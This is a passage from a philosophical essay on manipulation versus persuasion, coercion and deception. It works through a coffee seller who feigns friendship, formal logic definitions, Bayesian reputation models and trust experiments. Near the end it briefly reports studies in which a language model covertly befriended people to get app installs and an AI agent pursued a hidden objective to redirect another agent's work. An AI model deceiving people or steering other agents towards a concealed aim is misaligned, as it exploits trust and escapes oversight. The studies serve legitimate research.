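KBE can't express T, however, because its only "if" is the material conditional. The customer buys at w, u and v, so "if she doesn't buy, he will hurt her" is automatically true and believed by her in those worlds, however harmless he is. It is false in world a, where she doesn't buy and he doesn't hurt her. The set for "she believes the threat" is therefore {w, u, v}, the same as the set for her buying, and it is on the seller's list at both u and w. The open sale would still count as coercion, and the concealing seller would now count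 as a coercer too.

T needs a conditional about what he would do if she refused, and a way to express that an outcome is bad for her. The 2021 theory of Bonnet, Leturc, Lorini and Sartor has a next step and outcomes that are good or bad for each agent, so it would be a better basis for the formula, although it lacks the baseline. The formula should also require that she buy because of the threat. Anderson notes that on most pressure accounts, coercion occurs only if the target changes course.

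In a real case, "she knew exactly what he was up to" is evidence against concealment but not evidence of coercion. Finding coercion requires asking what she thought would happen if she said no.

### When the friendship becomes the threat

After a month of friendly messages, the customer still hasn't bought the machine. The seller writes that he thought they were friends, and that if she only wants free advice he doesn't see why he should keep in touch. She buys it that evening.

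Whether this is a threat depends on the baseline. If he had proposed on the first day to write to her regularly in return for a sale, it would have been an offer. After a month of friendliness, his messages are part of the normal course of events. Losing them would leave her worse off than she expects to be, so he can now threaten to stop writing. In Nozick's best-known example, a drug dealer tells a regular customer that he will cut off the supply unless the customer beats somebody up. This is also a threat, because the customer is used to getting his drugs.

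A moral baseline gives a less clear result, since nobody owes a customer friendly messages forever. On Anderson's enforcement approach, the case is probably not coercion, because the worst the man can do is stop writing, which gives him little power over what she can do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early account by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986), in which a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. He isn't convinced that he should take it, but he agrees in order to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward, but not overwhelmingly difficult. Several philosophers would call this manipulation by pressure. Faden, Beauchamp and King also call such cases manipulation, and place them between persuasion and coercion.

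Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) argue that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer mainly intends to get someone's agreement by deliberately pressing on features of her motivation that he thinks he can manipulate, rather than to convince her in good faith. On their account, it becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them. Most people could bear to lose a pen friend they had known for a month, so by this test the seller manipulates the customer but does not coerce her.

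The test is harder to apply to an isolated pensioner whose new friend is her only regular visitor and wants to be in her will. "Any rational person" might resist the threat of losing him, but she has much more to lose than most people. A test that leaves out her loneliness would class the threat as mild because it would be mild for somebody else. Once her loneliness is included, she may well be a victim of coercion, particularly if her other friends drifted away while he was taking up her time.

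None of this mentions that the friendship was a sales method, which matters on Greenspan's account. She holds that manipulation is often partly coercive and partly deceptive without being a clear case of either. Manipulators often rely on an implied threat of emotional discomfort, such as losing approval that the target has come to expect. But the target overestimates the threat because she doesn't know that someone arranged it. If the professor knew that his students had staged their boredom, he would find it much easier to ignore.

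In the same way, the customer gives in because she is afraid of losing a friend. If she knew why the seller had been writing to her, she would see that he was not her friend, and his threat would have little force. So although he makes the threat openly, it depends on what he is still hiding.

Greenspan describes manipulation as typically combining pressure and deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some cases involve only one of them, such as peer pressure in which nobody tries to create a false belief, or misdirection in which nobody applies pressure. These cases would refute a definition that required both, but Greenspan doesn't require both. She gives examples without deception, such as putting a colleague on the spot in a faculty meeting so that she finds it hard to decline an annoying task.

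Greenspan also describes a boss who presents every unpleasant job as a kindness, on the grounds that he could have assigned a worse one. The employees can see what he is doing, but they can't say so without seeming ungrateful. The seller gains the same protection by never quite stating his terms. If he said "Buy it or I'll stop being your friend," she could reply that friends don't say such things, but if he only sounds hurt, she has nothing definite to object to. Under the pressure approach, a threat counts even if it isn't explicit, as long as she understood it.

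The judge should therefore describe the two stages separately. For a month the seller built trust with a concealed aim, and then he used the attachment he had created to pressure the customer. Under Leturc and Bonnet's formulas, the whole episode counts as coercion and not manipulation because by the end she knows that he is deliberately getting her to buy, but this classification leaves out the month of trust-building that made the pressure possible.

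### Persuasion, and lying without saying anything

Leturc and Bonnet's formula for persuasion is much simpler:

E^d_i(B_j φ ∧ ψ), for at least one ψ in Σ

The seller deliberately makes the customer believe something. If this involves some form of concealment, it counts as deception in this system, so deception is one kind of persuasion. Both the concealing seller and the sincere seller persuade, so proving persuasion doesn't rule out either.

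Good arguments don't rule out manipulation either. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment at all but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because she has found that they care about it. They elect her, and Klenk thinks she has manipulated them. A seller can manipulate buyers in the same way with claims that would all check out.

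For deception, Leturc and Bonnet give two patterns. In what they call source concealment, an agent makes someone believe φ and makes sure that she doesn't know he is doing it:

E^d_i(B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j E^d_i B_j φ ∧ ψ), for at least one ψ in Σ

Their example is people who spread rumours on the stock market to get others to buy or sell. In the second pattern, the credible lie, the agent believes the opposite of φ and hides that:

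B_i ¬φ, and also E^d_i(B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j B_i ¬φ ∧ ψ) for at least one ψ in Σ

Like the formula for manipulation, the formula for source concealment is weak because it doesn't separately require deliberate persuasion. Leturc and Bonnet's formula for a credible lie avoids this problem by stating the hidden disbelief separately at the start. The manipulation formula needs the same repair.

Now let φ be "he is attentive because he cares about me". The concealing seller believes φ is false, deliberately makes the customer believe it, and makes sure she doesn't know that he disbelieves it. So he has told a credible lie, although every sentence he wrote to her was true. Leturc and Bonnet quote a definition of lying by the philosopher James Mahon that requires a statement the speaker believes to be false, but their formula contains no statement. They left out an operator for communication because they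 wanted to describe a lie by its effect on the listener. As a result, they can't distinguish lying to someone from smiling at her insincerely. Their "credible lie" is better understood as a form of deception.

### Can he deceive her if everything he says is true?

There is a straightforward argument that the seller can deceive the customer through his behavior alone. He acts as if he cares about her and intends her to believe it, knowing that he doesn't. Deliberately giving someone a belief you know to be false is deception, whether you do it with words or with a month of kind attention.

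Radim Belohrad extends this to all manipulation. He argues that manipulators always deceive, because they always hide their real intentions and so give their targets false beliefs about the manipulator's state of mind. Cohen rejects both steps. He argues that manipulators don't always hide their intentions, since some manipulation, such as guilt trips, is open. His argument against the second step matters more here because, if it is right, even a seller who hides his aim does not thereby deceive.

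Cohen first distinguishes deceiving someone from keeping her in the dark. Following Thomas Carson, he holds that a person who withholds information deceives her only if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation that he will provide it. Otherwise, he may merely leave her ignorant. Cohen then argues that people have no general obligation to reveal their intentions. If they did, they would have to give up their privacy to have a conversation, which he thinks would injure their dignity.

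Cohen also points out that a manipulator can cause false beliefs without meaning to. For example, Paul sets out to make Mary like him, and as a result she comes to believe various false things that he didn't intend her to believe. Paul has manipulated Mary, but on Cohen's view he hasn't deceived her.

Cohen combines these points in the case of Nicole, who asks Isaac for a shelf in order to cheer him up. She expects him to mistake her reason for coming, but Cohen denies that she deceives him. She told him truthfully that she needed a shelf, and neighbours don't expect each other to explain their kinder motives.

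Cohen's argument is convincing about silence. A seller who writes to a buyer only about coffee and never mentions his hopes of a sale is entitled to some privacy about that motive. But he doesn't need to feign concern to protect his privacy, because being polite would protect it just as well. If he asks about her mother's operation so that she will think he worries about her, he is giving her false information about his motives, and a right to withhold the truth doesn't obviously cover that.

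Carson's conditions also suggest that the seller deceived his customer. She relied on him to judge whether the machine was right for her, and he encouraged her to. Someone who accepts that role creates an expectation that he will mention any strong incentive he has to judge badly. Isaac never relied on Nicole in that way. Some readers will still think that she deceived him, kindly and harmlessly, and Cohen's argument doesn't make that view unreasonable.

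Part of charm also works more like the blue tranquilizers. Cohen says the company selling them isn't deceiving anyone, because the false belief comes from an association and not from anything the company asserts, even implicitly. A seller's pleasant voice might make his coffee machine seem better in the same way. His question about her mother is different, because it implies that he wants to know.

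The judge should ask which belief was false and how the customer came to hold it. If she was wrong about the water tank because the seller lied, that is plain deception about the goods. If she was wrong about his reasons for being kind, and he encouraged the mistake, he deceived her about himself. If she never had a belief about his reasons, he may only have concealed them.

An act can be both deceptive and manipulative. The concealing seller, for example, manipulates the customer partly by deceiving her about his motive. Deception is "plain" when it involves nothing beyond the lie. Cohen's example is Smith, who wakes up in a bad mood and tells a stranger asking the way to the market that he doesn't know, so that the stranger will leave him alone. Cohen says this lie isn't manipulation, because Smith doesn't get inside the stranger's head or give him a part in a scheme. Under Leturc and Bonnet's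 definition, however, it looks like destructive manipulation if Smith meant to stop the stranger from asking anything else and made sure that he wouldn't realize it. The disagreement hardly affects trust-building, because there the manipulator has a scheme in which the target plays a large part.

### Does charm involve a trick?

Many philosophers think deception is one form of something broader, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trickery. Robert Noggle proposed the best-known version of this view in 1996. He holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should suit the situation. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals as the manipulator sees them.

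The concealing seller does this in several ways. He gives the customer a false belief about his motives and leads her to feel grateful for what was really a sales campaign. He also keeps her attention on the quality of the machine and away from the fact that, at two cups a day, it is a waste of money for her. This is so even though his claims about the machine are true.

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. A political adviser who appeals to a president's wish for re-election may make him act far more selfishly than he should, but the adviser is only giving him a reason he cares about. Barnhill therefore adds the condition that the manipulator makes the target fall short in ways that typically are not in the target's self-interest, or are unlikely to be in the present context. The seller would still be a manipulator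 if the machine suited the customer perfectly, because trusting people who only pretend to care about you is typically bad for you.

Charm is a problem for both accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that charm offensives don't seem to involve trickery, and it isn't clear that they leave the target with any faulty belief or feeling, since the person she comes to like may in fact be likeable. Klenk makes the same objection about charm, peer pressure and guilt trips.

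Two of Barnhill's examples suggest a partial answer. A nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill calls this manipulation, although it is good for him, but asking someone out flirtatiously needn't be manipulative. A likely explanation is that someone's charm is a good reason to spend an evening with them but has no bearing on whether to take a pill or buy a coffee machine. The customer's liking for the seller may therefore be appropriate, but she shouldn't give it weight when deciding what to buy.

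This doesn't cover every case. The open seller's customer might like him, realize that liking him is no evidence about the machine, and buy it anyway as a treat for both of them. It is hard to find a fault in her state of mind, so a trickery account implies that the open seller hasn't manipulated her.

Klenk also objects that the voters seem to respond just as they should to the politician with the good arguments, so a defender of the trickery account has to find some ideal that she made them violate. If that ideal is "don't act on insincere influence", the account becomes circular, because it then defines manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated. The concealing seller doesn't raise this difficulty, because his customer bases her decision on a false belief about why he is attentive, which violates the ordinary ideal that beliefs should be true.

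Noggle's 2025 theory also tries to cover pressure. He now treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces an akratic choice, which the target makes against her own better judgement. A customer makes such a choice when she thinks "I shouldn't buy this" but buys it because the seller sounds hurt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether pressure always works this way, and the threatened friendship gives some reason for doubt. The customer might calmly decide that a good friend is worth more to her than £300, in which case she isn't acting against her better judgement. Her mistake is believing that he is a friend, so Noggle's account still applies, but because of the false belief rather than the pressure. If the friendship were real and the friend used it to get a sale, she might make no mistake,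 though many people would still call him manipulative.

Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, describes manipulation as intentional interference with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. The manipulator wants her either not to do what she has reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility covers the customer whom the machine suits perfectly. She was right to buy it, but did so because she believed in a concern that didn't exist.

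It still isn't obvious which reasons count, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for accounts of this type. The customer responded very well to the reasons she knew of, since a knowledgeable person who seemed to be looking out for her had recommended the machine. But his recommendation was actually worth much less than she thought. Renzo's account gives the expected verdict on the concealing seller only if we judge her reasons by the facts rather than by what she knew.

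Renzo also requires the interference to be intentional, whereas on Klenk's account carelessness is enough. Carelessness may describe a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level, but the seller who conceals his aim needs his customer to misunderstand him and deliberately misleads her.

### The four cases compared

The table assumes that the concealing seller put on a show of concern and that the customer relied on it.

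| Case | Threat | False belief that he deliberately causes | Concealed aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing seller | No | Yes, about why he is attentive | Yes | Manipulation through trust, partly by deception about his motive |
| Sincere seller | No | No | No | Persuasion |
| Open seller | No | No | No | Open influence; manipulation only on accounts that don't require concealment or a trick |
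| Robber | Yes | Not needed, though a toy gun would add one | No | Coercion |

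## Inferring a hidden aim from conduct

The concealing seller's aim makes him a manipulator, but nobody else can observe it, so a judge has to infer it from what he did. This is hard because, until the decisive moment, a competent manipulator does very little that a sincere person wouldn't.

### An adviser who might be an enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) presents an economic model in which a person must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she doesn't know. Since any adviser could claim to be reliable, he has to show it by consistently giving her accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser has as much reason to do this as a friendly one. He tells the truth while the stakes are low so that she will believe him when they are high, and then he misleads her.

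*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) retells Robert Cialdini's story about a waiter called Vincent. When the first guest at a large table chose a starter, Vincent would say that it wasn't at its best that evening and suggest a cheaper one. Later he recommended the most expensive wine, and the guests tended to take his advice. A waiter who honestly thought the starter was poor that evening would have said the same thing.

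Sobel's theory also explains why people can deal with each other for years without a binding contract. Even a selfish adviser stays honest if his good reputation is worth more to him than anything he could gain by exploiting it. He may have no plan to betray anyone, and it would be a mistake to accuse him of hiding one.

Unlike Sobel's enemy, the coffee seller never needs to lie, and his interests conflict with the customer's only when the machine that suits him doesn't suit her. So below, "betraying" her means using her trust to sell her something he would have advised against if he had been looking out for her.

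### What an honest record proves

Suppose that the customer starts out 90% sure that the seller is sincere. A sincere seller never betrays her. A strategic one betrays her with probability d in each round, where a round is one order or one piece of advice. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, says that after n honest rounds she should believe he is sincere with probability

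0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − d)^n)

For example, a market might have 900 sincere sellers and 100 strategic ones. If d is 0.2, a fifth of the remaining strategic sellers give themselves away in each round. After five rounds, about 33 strategic sellers and all 900 sincere ones still have a clean record, so 900 of these 933 sellers, or about 96.5%, are sincere.

The result depends heavily on d:

| Chance that a strategic seller betrays in each round | At the start | After 5 honest rounds | After 10 | After 20 |
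|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 92.1% | 93.8% | 96.2% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The bottom row describes a strategic seller who is waiting. For now he is certain to be honest, just as a sincere seller is, so his honesty doesn't help the customer tell which kind of seller he is. Twenty good experiences may make her feel surer of him without giving her any more reason to trust him.

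Her risk in the next round differs even more between the two cases than her belief in his sincerity. After five honest rounds with d at 0.2, there is a 3.5% chance that the seller is strategic and a 20% chance that a strategic seller will betray her this time, so the risk is about 0.7%. If strategic sellers wait for the big order and she is about to place it, the same five honest rounds leave her with the full 10% risk.

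She probably doesn't know which kind of strategic seller she might face. Suppose half of the hundred are impatient, with d at 0.2, and the other half wait. After five honest rounds, about 16 of the impatient sellers and all 50 of the patient ones remain, so her confidence that a seller is honest should be about 93%. More honest rounds can never raise it above 94.7%, which is 900 out of 950. Impatient manipulators rarely keep a clean record for long, so most manipulators who do are patient.

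All this assumes that she would notice a betrayal, and she may well not. The £300 machine works perfectly, so she may count that sale as another honest round, and she may have counted some earlier dishonest rounds as honest too.

### Why waiting pays

A strategic seller won't necessarily be patient. Suppose that he could make an extra £10 by betraying the customer today, after which she would never trust him again. Alternatively, he could stay honest for ten rounds and then make £200 on a large order. Money later is worth less to him than money now, and if each round of delay reduces its value by 5%, the £200 is worth

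200 × 0.95^10 ≈ £120

today. He should wait. In fact, he could wait up to 58 rounds before the £200 was worth less than the £10, which for a customer who orders every month is nearly five years.

The 5% can also stand for the chance in each round that the customer moves away, loses interest or finds him out. If that chance were 30%, £200 after ten rounds would be worth less than £6, and he would do better to take the £10. An honest record is therefore better evidence when customers come and go, as in selling souvenirs to tourists, because a dishonest seller there has little reason to hold back. It is weakest as evidence in long, steady relationships, though people rely on it most there.

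The calculation also affects what we can infer when an honest act costs the seller money. If he talks the customer out of a grinder that would have earned him £50, he may be putting her interests first, but a strategic seller who expected the large order would also give up £50 to protect about £120. Only a sacrifice of more than about £120 would be hard to explain as an investment. Anyone judging the act therefore needs to know roughly what he stood to gain later, as well as what he gave up.

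### Truth for four periods and a lie in the fifth

Sobel showed that a person can benefit from being honest first and dishonest later. Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether people do this and whether it works, in experiments in Paris with 417 participants, most of them undergraduates.

A sender and a receiver play for twenty periods. In each period the computer picks 0 or 1 at random and shows it only to the sender, who tells the receiver which it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then chooses any number between 0 and 1 and earns more the closer it is to the computer's number. The payments are designed so that a receiver who thinks there is a 70% chance of a 1 does best to choose 0.7. At the end of each period the receiver learns the computer's number and can tell whether the sender lied. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other.

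One in five senders was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people, who earned more the further the receiver was from the truth. In the main version, the experimenters told receivers that human senders lied about half the time, but not how those senders earned money.

About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth. Over the first five periods they earned 361 points on average, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier.

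Standard game theory predicts that only about 14% of hostile senders would wait until the fifth period to lie. This prediction is based on an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. If every hostile sender waited until the fifth period, receivers would expect a lie then and ignore the message, so the senders would gain nothing from helping them for four periods. In equilibrium, therefore, some hostile senders wait and others lie early, and both do equally well. In the experiment, waiting did better than lying early because too few receivers expected the lie.

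Of the receivers who had seen no lie by the fifth period, 57% trusted the sender at least as much in that period as in the one before. Only 24% had grown steadily more trusting and then turned cautious when it mattered. They earned 695 points, compared with 615 for the others.

In Ettinger and Jehiel's data, receivers underestimated the chance that a sender with a clean record was about to lie. In 212 of the 500 pairings, the receiver had seen no lie by the fifth period. Human senders made up 400 of the pairings, and 28% of them, or 112, had a clean record and were about to lie. That is slightly more than half of the 212, but receivers' choices imply that they put the chance at about 29% on average.

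Ettinger and Jehiel explain this with a theory of deception that they first published in 2010. In this theory, some people know how others behave on average but not how that behavior depends on the situation. A receiver of this kind hears that human senders lie half the time and treats each message from a human as the toss of a coin. Her reasoning then has the same form as the customer's above, with a starting belief of 20% instead of 90% and d at 0.5. After four true messages she thinks

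0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^4) = 0.8

so there is an 80% chance that she is dealing with the computer, and only a 10% chance that the next message is false. Her arithmetic is correct. Her mistake is to assume that lies are spread evenly, when a sender who understands her will save his for the fifth period.

The theory fits the main results well if three quarters of both senders and receivers reason in this coarse way. The fit for senders is weaker evidence, since Ettinger and Jehiel chose the proportion to match the 28%. But the same proportion also roughly predicts how many receivers turned cautious, a result it wasn't chosen to match.

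Experience with this tactic helped receivers guard against it. In the last two of each participant's five games, 30% of receivers who had met the tactic before turned cautious at the fifth period, compared with 3% of those who had not. Experience helped more when receivers also knew that senders profited from misleading them. In that version, the tactic earned senders more than the alternatives in the first two games, but not in the last three. Similarly, a customer who knows that a seller works on commission may learn more from one bad purchase than a customer who doesn't.

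There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 28%. When the game ended after the fifth period, only 5% of senders used the tactic, which neither theory predicts. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that the simpler game made people reason differently, but the quota on lies may also explain the difference. In the twenty-period games, senders had a quota of nine to eleven lies, so they had to tell the truth about half the time anyway and lost little by doing so early. The short game was simpler and also had no quota, so we can't tell which change mattered.

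The receivers also had no relationship with the senders, only a record of true and false messages. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a good record, not whether they trust in Baier's sense, which means relying on someone's goodwill. A customer who has been treated kindly for a month might be even less cautious than the receivers were, or she might notice things about the person that such a record doesn't show.

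### Suspecting people who have no hidden aim

People can also be too suspicious of someone with a clean record. In the same experiment, receivers who had seen no lie were generally more suspicious than they should have been, except in the fifth period. Even after 15 or more true messages in a row, they put the chance that the next would be false at 6% or more on average. By then the sender had to be the computer, because no human sender had more than 11 true messages to use. Receivers didn't know the exact quota, but they knew that human senders lied about half the time, which made 15 true messages in a row extremely unlikely from a human sender.

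The receivers didn't adjust enough to the situation. They were too wary when little was at stake and not wary enough when a lot was.

People often misjudge real sellers by treating behavior that is consistent with manipulation as proof of it. Suppose all 100 strategic sellers ask after the customer's family, and so do half of the 900 sincere ones. Then 550 sellers ask, and 100 of them are strategic. A customer who concludes that any seller who asks about her mother is after something will be wrong more than four times out of five.

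A motive is even weaker evidence of a hidden aim, because every seller would like to make a sale. Jones's point that friendliness looks more suspect the more someone needs our favour describes how people react. That reaction can be unfair, since a sincere seller who needs one more sale by Friday may be acting just as he would if he didn't need it.

Several weak signs can add up. If a sign is twice as common among strategic sellers as among sincere ones, it doubles the odds that a seller is strategic. Starting odds of 1:9 (10%) would become 2:9 (about 18%), and three such signs would raise them to 8:9 (about 47%). But this works only if the signs are independent. A talkative seller may write often, remember birthdays and ask personal questions, all because he is talkative, and a judge who counts these as three separate signs will overestimate the odds that he is strategic.

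Unjustified suspicion is also harder to correct than unjustified trust. A customer who trusts the wrong seller may eventually find out, but one who turns away a sincere seller never gets the good advice that could have changed her mind.

### Two studies where the researchers set the aim

Researchers don't have to infer an agent's aim if they assign it themselves. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to chat by text with two partners every day for a week. The participants believed that both were human, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46% did so at the model's request, compared with 18% at the human's. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the model.

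The sample was small and came mostly from one university's community, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The study therefore doesn't show that the extra trust produced the extra installations. It does show that people can receive friendly texts for a week, followed by a request, without most of them recognizing what they are dealing with. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a language model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues think this was mainly hindsight, with people reinterpreting oddities they had explained away at the time. The question was also easier by then, because participants knew that exactly one partner was artificial. The feeling of obviousness therefore isn't much evidence when someone says of a former friend "looking back, it was obvious", though they may be right about the friend.

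In one setting in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two artificial agents worked on research side by side, and in some runs one had a hidden objective of redirecting the other's work. The objective made the other agent more likely to change direction, by about 21 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. The researchers could measure this only by comparing many runs with and without the objective. A judge deciding whether a seller had a hidden aim usually has a single case and can't rerun it with a sincere seller.

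### Evidence that can separate the two sellers

The two sellers act differently only when the customer's interests conflict with the strategic seller's aim and he thinks the time has come to pursue it. Useful evidence therefore comes from occasions when honesty was against the seller's own interests, not from how often he was honest when it was also good for business.

**Rising stakes.** If the seller's requests grew with the customer's trust, from a bag of beans to a grinder to a £300 machine, the pattern could reflect either a patient seller's strategy or a sensible customer's caution with a seller she didn't know. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a game in which an adviser repeatedly informs someone who may secretly have different interests. If the possible conflict is large and the other person's reputation is poor enough to begin with, the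 best arrangement for both is to start with small stakes and let them grow. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes should be and the faster they should rise. In this game the person with the hidden interests is the one receiving advice, but the lesson applies to sellers too.

The seller's behavior when much more money was at stake is more informative. In the months of small orders, he may have asked what the customer needed, mentioned drawbacks and suggested that she wait for the sales. If he did none of this when selling her the expensive machine, he was careful about her interests only when he stood to lose little money by it. Even this can mislead, because after a year of orders a sincere seller might think he already knows what she needs and not bother to ask.

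A strategic seller has no reason to be attentive once he has made the sale or given up on it. So it helps to know whether he still answered the customer's questions about descaling the machine after she bought it, or how he treated her after she said she was keeping her old one. His conduct towards other people can be even more useful, because he can't have arranged all of it for her. Nobody at a single table could tell that Vincent's remark about the starter was a technique, but anyone who watched several tables would have heard him say it about whatever the first guest ordered. Likewise, if the seller writes warm, personal messages only to customers who are about to spend money, his temperament doesn't easily explain it.

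Staying friendly after a sale suggests sincerity only if the seller thought he had nothing more to gain. He may be hoping to sell the customer a more expensive machine next year, or may want a good review. Writing less after a sale doesn't by itself show a hidden aim, because a sincere seller also does so once the customer stops asking questions and other people start. The change is suspicious when it is abrupt and the seller had presented his attention as friendship, since a friend would usually stay in touch after being paid.

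**Reaction to checking.** The concealing seller's claims about the machine are all true, so he can invite the customer to check them, whereas another seller with something to hide might discourage her from reading reviews or hurry her when she wants to ask her brother's opinion. But the concealing seller can't welcome a check on whether she needs the machine. A judge should therefore look at how he reacted when someone else raised that question. If he happily sent links to reviews but kept changing the subject when her brother mentioned the two cups a day, the difference between the two reactions is better evidence than either would be alone.

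People who expect checks also adapt to them. In a financial-market experiment by the economist Marie Claire Villeval and her colleagues, people concerned about their reputation still lied, but they replaced lies that others could detect with lies that they could deny. A buyer can easily check the claim "This has a stainless steel boiler" but would find it almost impossible to refute "I think it would suit you." A seller who has passed every check may therefore still have misled the buyer through claims that can't be checked.

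A bad reaction to being checked doesn't prove a hidden aim. Someone who has given honest advice for a year may take a sudden demand for evidence as an accusation and respond coldly because he is hurt. A strategic seller who has prepared for the question may respond much better.

**Answers to a direct question.** The customer can ask the seller whether he is being attentive because he hopes to sell her something. He then has to admit it, avoid the question or lie. If he lies and a judge later learns the truth, the lie is strong evidence that he was concealing the aim on purpose, because it rules out the innocent explanation that the subject never came up.

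For the customer, who doesn't yet know the truth, the answer may do more harm than good. Some participants in the study by Gressel and colleagues briefly suspected that one of their partners was artificial, but nearly all of them eventually concluded that it was human. One had asked directly, received a plausible denial and believed it. A trusting person who asks such a question often hopes for reassurance, and asking can make her feel that she has been careful enough.

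An honest-sounding admission can also mislead. If the seller says that of course he would love to sell her a machine, she may conclude that he has no secrets, when his real aim is a five-year contract for coffee beans. A sincere seller may also give a false answer out of embarrassment. He hopes for a sale, as every seller does, but that isn't why he is being kind, and saying "No, not at all!" is easier than explaining his mixed motives accurately.

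A better question is one that the seller's aim would give him a reason to answer wrongly. She could ask, "Do you earn commission on this one?", and someone could check the answer. She could also ask, "Would you buy it if you drank two cups a day?" If he thinks she shouldn't buy it, he must either say so and risk losing the sale or give advice he knows is bad. If he tells her not to buy it, that counts in his favour to the extent that he wasn't aiming for a larger sale. If he tells her to go ahead, he may sincerely believe that good coffee is worth £300 at two cups a day, so a judge would want to know what he has told other people who drink as little as she does.

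## Judging whether it was wrong

Suppose the seller earned the customer's trust in order to sell her the coffee machine, and made sure she didn't know that was his aim. He manipulated her by Leturc and Bonnet's definition. That doesn't settle whether he wronged her, because the definition includes neither harm to the target nor benefit to the manipulator.

He can be compared with a woman whose old friend is addicted to heroin and stops answering the phone to anyone who brings up treatment. For two months she visits the friend every week with food, plays cards with him and doesn't mention treatment. By then he trusts her more than anyone. When she tells him that a clinic has a bed free on Monday and that he should take it, he goes. She planned this before her first visit and deliberately hid the plan from him.

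Her plan has the same structure as the seller's. Most people would judge her much less harshly, if at all, so an explanation of what the seller did wrong should account for the difference.

### Whose interest it serves

Plenty of manipulation benefits the target, so the friend could be a manipulator without acting for their own benefit. Greenspan describes a teacher who feigns uncritical enthusiasm for her subject, ignoring problems that might put off a beginner, because she thinks the students will gain from studying it. Someone else cheers up a depressed friend by drawing his attention to the good things in his life, and doesn't tell him the aim because that might spoil the effect. An employee gets her boss to adopt a plan by letting him think it was his own.

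Self-interested manipulation can also be fairly harmless. In Greenspan's opening example, Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence, and his friends pay him for a turn. So knowing who gained isn't enough to determine whether an act was manipulation, or whether it was wrong.

Greenspan thinks these people have different excuses. We expect teachers and friends to look after us in ways that include some tactful management, and the students would probably endorse the teacher's method as well as its result. The employee's excuse is that her boss wouldn't consider the plan if he knew it was hers. Greenspan calls manipulation "compensatory" when it makes up for an existing unfairness like this.

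Kind motives don't remove every objection, though. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you towards a goal you already have still imposes an end on you, because she doesn't leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it. The addict's friend may well have been right that he should go into treatment on Monday, but she made that decision for him.

### Harm

The customer would have a complaint against the seller if she came across his notes on how to befriend her, even if he had done her no harm. The obvious harm is that she spent £300 on a machine she hardly needed. But suppose the price was fair, she enjoys making coffee for visitors, and a year later she would happily buy the same machine again. If manipulation were wrong only because of the harm it does, the seller would have done nothing wrong in this case.

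Even if the hurt she feels on reading the notes counts as a harm, it doesn't explain why his conduct was wrong. If it did, a seller who burned his notes so that she never found out would have done nothing wrong.

A more convincing explanation is that he took a risk with her money, since he would have sold her the machine whether or not it suited her. But a more careful seller might first learn from her sister that she is about to start working from home and will use the machine all day, and then spend the same month pretending to be her friend. He would be taking very little risk with her money, yet he would still seem to have treated her badly.

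The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target. On that view, nobody could object to manipulating people for their own good, and the friend did nothing wrong if the treatment was likely to help. Harm does make manipulation worse, so a seller who manipulates a pensioner who needs the £300 for heating is more blameworthy than one whose customer barely notices the expense.

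### Autonomy

Perhaps the seller interfered with the customer's autonomy, meaning her ability to run her life by her own reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes an objection of this kind in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), arguing on Kantian grounds that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. He also objects on welfarist grounds, which concern how well people's lives go. A manipulator replaces the choice of the person whose life is at stake with that of an outsider who probably knows less about it.

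The welfarist argument fits the original sale very well, because the customer knew how little coffee she drank and the seller's friendship kept her from thinking about it. It applies much less well to the seller who consulted the customer's sister, so explaining what he did wrong requires the Kantian objection.

Sarah Buss attacked that objection in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulation doesn't take away the target's choice and usually presupposes that the target will choose. The seller's plan, for example, depended on the customer deciding to buy. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to ever be manipulated, because so much manipulation is benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves manipulation and may even require it.

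Defenders of autonomy can reply that false beliefs make someone worse at getting what she wants, even if she does all the choosing herself. That reply applies to the customer with the useless machine but not to the one who loves hers, because she got what she wanted.

Greenspan's reply, which covers both customers, is that a manipulated person is typically deluded about how far she is the agent of her own action, because she can't see someone else's part in it. The happy customer thinks she decided with a friend's help, when he had been working for weeks to make the decision for her. Buss could fairly insist that the customer still made the decision herself, and how much this matters depends on how demanding one's idea of autonomy is.

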